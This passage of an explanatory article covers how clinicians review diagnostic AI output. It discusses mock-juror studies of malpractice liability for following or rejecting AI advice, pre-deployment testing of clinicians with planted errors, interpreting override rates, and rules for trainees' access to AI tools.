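Knowing the context of a case helps clinicians catch some AI errors. The advanced residents in Ankara recognised risk estimates that did not fit the case, which the early residents often failed to do. Context helps less when the software has missed something, because there is no odd output to notice. AHRQ also notes that hospitals often buy AI to save clinicians' time, and clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to achieve that saving.

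### Liability for following and for disagreeing

According to Sánchez, a clinician may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Courts have decided few such cases. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

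Most of the evidence therefore comes from mock jurors. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the method of a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, which Bettelheim (2026) also covers in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

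In the brain bleed case, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too and just over 56% when the case did not mention AI. In the missed cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

Learning how often the AI was wrong made jurors more lenient. The share siding with the patient fell from half to a third when the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong. The share fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when the AI had flagged the bleed and jurors learned that half of its positive findings were false, according to AZmed, which sells AI for radiology.

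In every version of these cases, the radiologist had missed something real. The study didn't test how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy. It still suggests that radiologists have a legal reason to act on any flag, and two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would. In the formula, this pressure would raise k for findings that the AI flags correctly and lower c for its false alarms. Bernstein worries that the pressure will lead to unnecessary scans, which Sánchez considers plausible but untested.

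An experiment on treatment decisions also supports this. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave American and German participants a case in which a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy. The participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, American laypeople gave the doctor 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians, whose opinions as court-appointed experts often decide such cases in Germany, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were similar.

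A doctor who rejected the standard dose also departed from normal practice, which alone could explain the lower rating. But American laypeople rated the non-standard dose at 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the AI had advised against it, so the AI's support apparently gave the doctor some protection. German laypeople rated it almost the same in both cases (4.80 and 4.73).

Hospitals may be able to reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI by having radiologists read scans both before and after seeing its output. In a follow-up study by Bernstein's group, according to Penn State, nearly 75% of mock jurors found that a radiologist who read a scan once and disagreed with the AI had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's output. Judging first may also help clinicians resist wrong advice,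 but reading twice takes more time.

Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish their products' limitations and performance. Publishing error rates might help radiologists in court, if real jurors respond as the mock jurors did. But removing all liability for following wrong advice could give clinicians less reason to check it.

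### Testing users before launch

A hospital could find out whether review works by testing its clinicians with planted errors before it deploys a tool. It would first need to run the AI on its own patients without showing anyone the output. This silent test would measure the model's local accuracy and record how clinicians perform unaided. Sánchez recommends silent testing for models that hospitals import from other countries, where patients may differ.

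The hospital could then estimate c from planted errors. If 20 clinicians each read ten cases with wrong advice, the estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. For one clinician reading ten such cases, the margin would be about 30 points, which is too wide to judge whether that clinician can use the tool safely.

A test made up only of planted errors would measure c but not k, which matters more. With a model that is 95% accurate, raising k by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to joint accuracy, while raising c by one point adds 0.05. To measure a k of about 97% to within one point, the hospital would need roughly 1,100 readings with right advice, or 55 from each of the 20 clinicians, and more in practice because readings by the same person are not independent. A large department could run a test of this size, but a small clinic probably could not, so regulators could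 reasonably expect developers to run it before they sell the product.

The hospital should test clinicians with the model's own past mistakes where it can, and include enough correct advice that the test does not make them wary.

### Monitoring override rates

After deploying the AI, a hospital could track how often clinicians override it. Sánchez proposes studying this rate as a safety indicator but warns that it is hard to interpret. A rate near zero could mean that the model is very good or that clinicians accept everything it suggests. A high rate could come from vigilance or from fatigue with constant alerts.

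This table uses the formula to show how serious the ambiguity is. Every reviewer in it overrides a 95%-accurate model on 4.85% of cases. Each case again has two possible answers.

| Reviewer | Right answers overturned, per 1,000 cases | Mistakes corrected, per 1,000 cases | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only right answers | 48.5 | 0 | 90.15% |
| Reviewer in the first example | 28.5 | 20 | 94.15% |
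| Overrides only mistakes | 0 | 48.5 | 99.85% |

An override rate becomes informative when someone checks whether the clinician or the AI was right. Checking the overrides is manageable, since there are only about 49 per 1,000 cases. But the 30 uncorrected mistakes in the first example are all among the roughly 950 cases where the clinician and the AI agreed. A department would also have to recheck a random sample of those cases, or follow the patients until the missed disease appears, as MASAI did with interval cancers.

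Written reasons would make the overrides easier to judge. Sánchez cites the ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that doctors should have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the AI made it, and should record that reason. Sánchez also suggests regularly testing clinicians without AI to detect any loss of skill. Nobody knows how often to test or how large a decline the tests could detect. The Polish study needed more than 1,400 colonoscopies to detect its decline, so a yearly test of one doctor would detect only a very large one.

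### Different access for trainees

Beginners follow wrong advice more often, so a hospital might restrict their access to AI. But residents also gained more from the AI than specialists did in both the ear study and the aneurysm study, so a ban would be harmful if trainees make decisions that nobody else checks.

A better rule might let trainees use the tool and send their disagreements with it to a senior colleague. The junior residents in the ear study were usually wrong when they overruled the AI, so a senior's review would often have been worthwhile. The rule would not catch wrong advice that the trainee accepts, which is the main danger for this group. To catch those errors, seniors would also have to review some of the cases where the trainee and the AI agree, preferably before seeing either opinion.

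Access to AI could depend on a test of skill at the specific task, since years of training poorly predict who resists wrong advice. Trainees could also record their own diagnosis first and work some sessions without AI, as Sánchez suggests, to preserve their independent reasoning. Nobody has yet compared such rules in a trial. Sánchez proposes one that would randomly assign residency programmes to give trainees early access to AI or not. Examiners who did not know which programme a trainee came from would then score the trainee's unaided reasoning on difficult cases.
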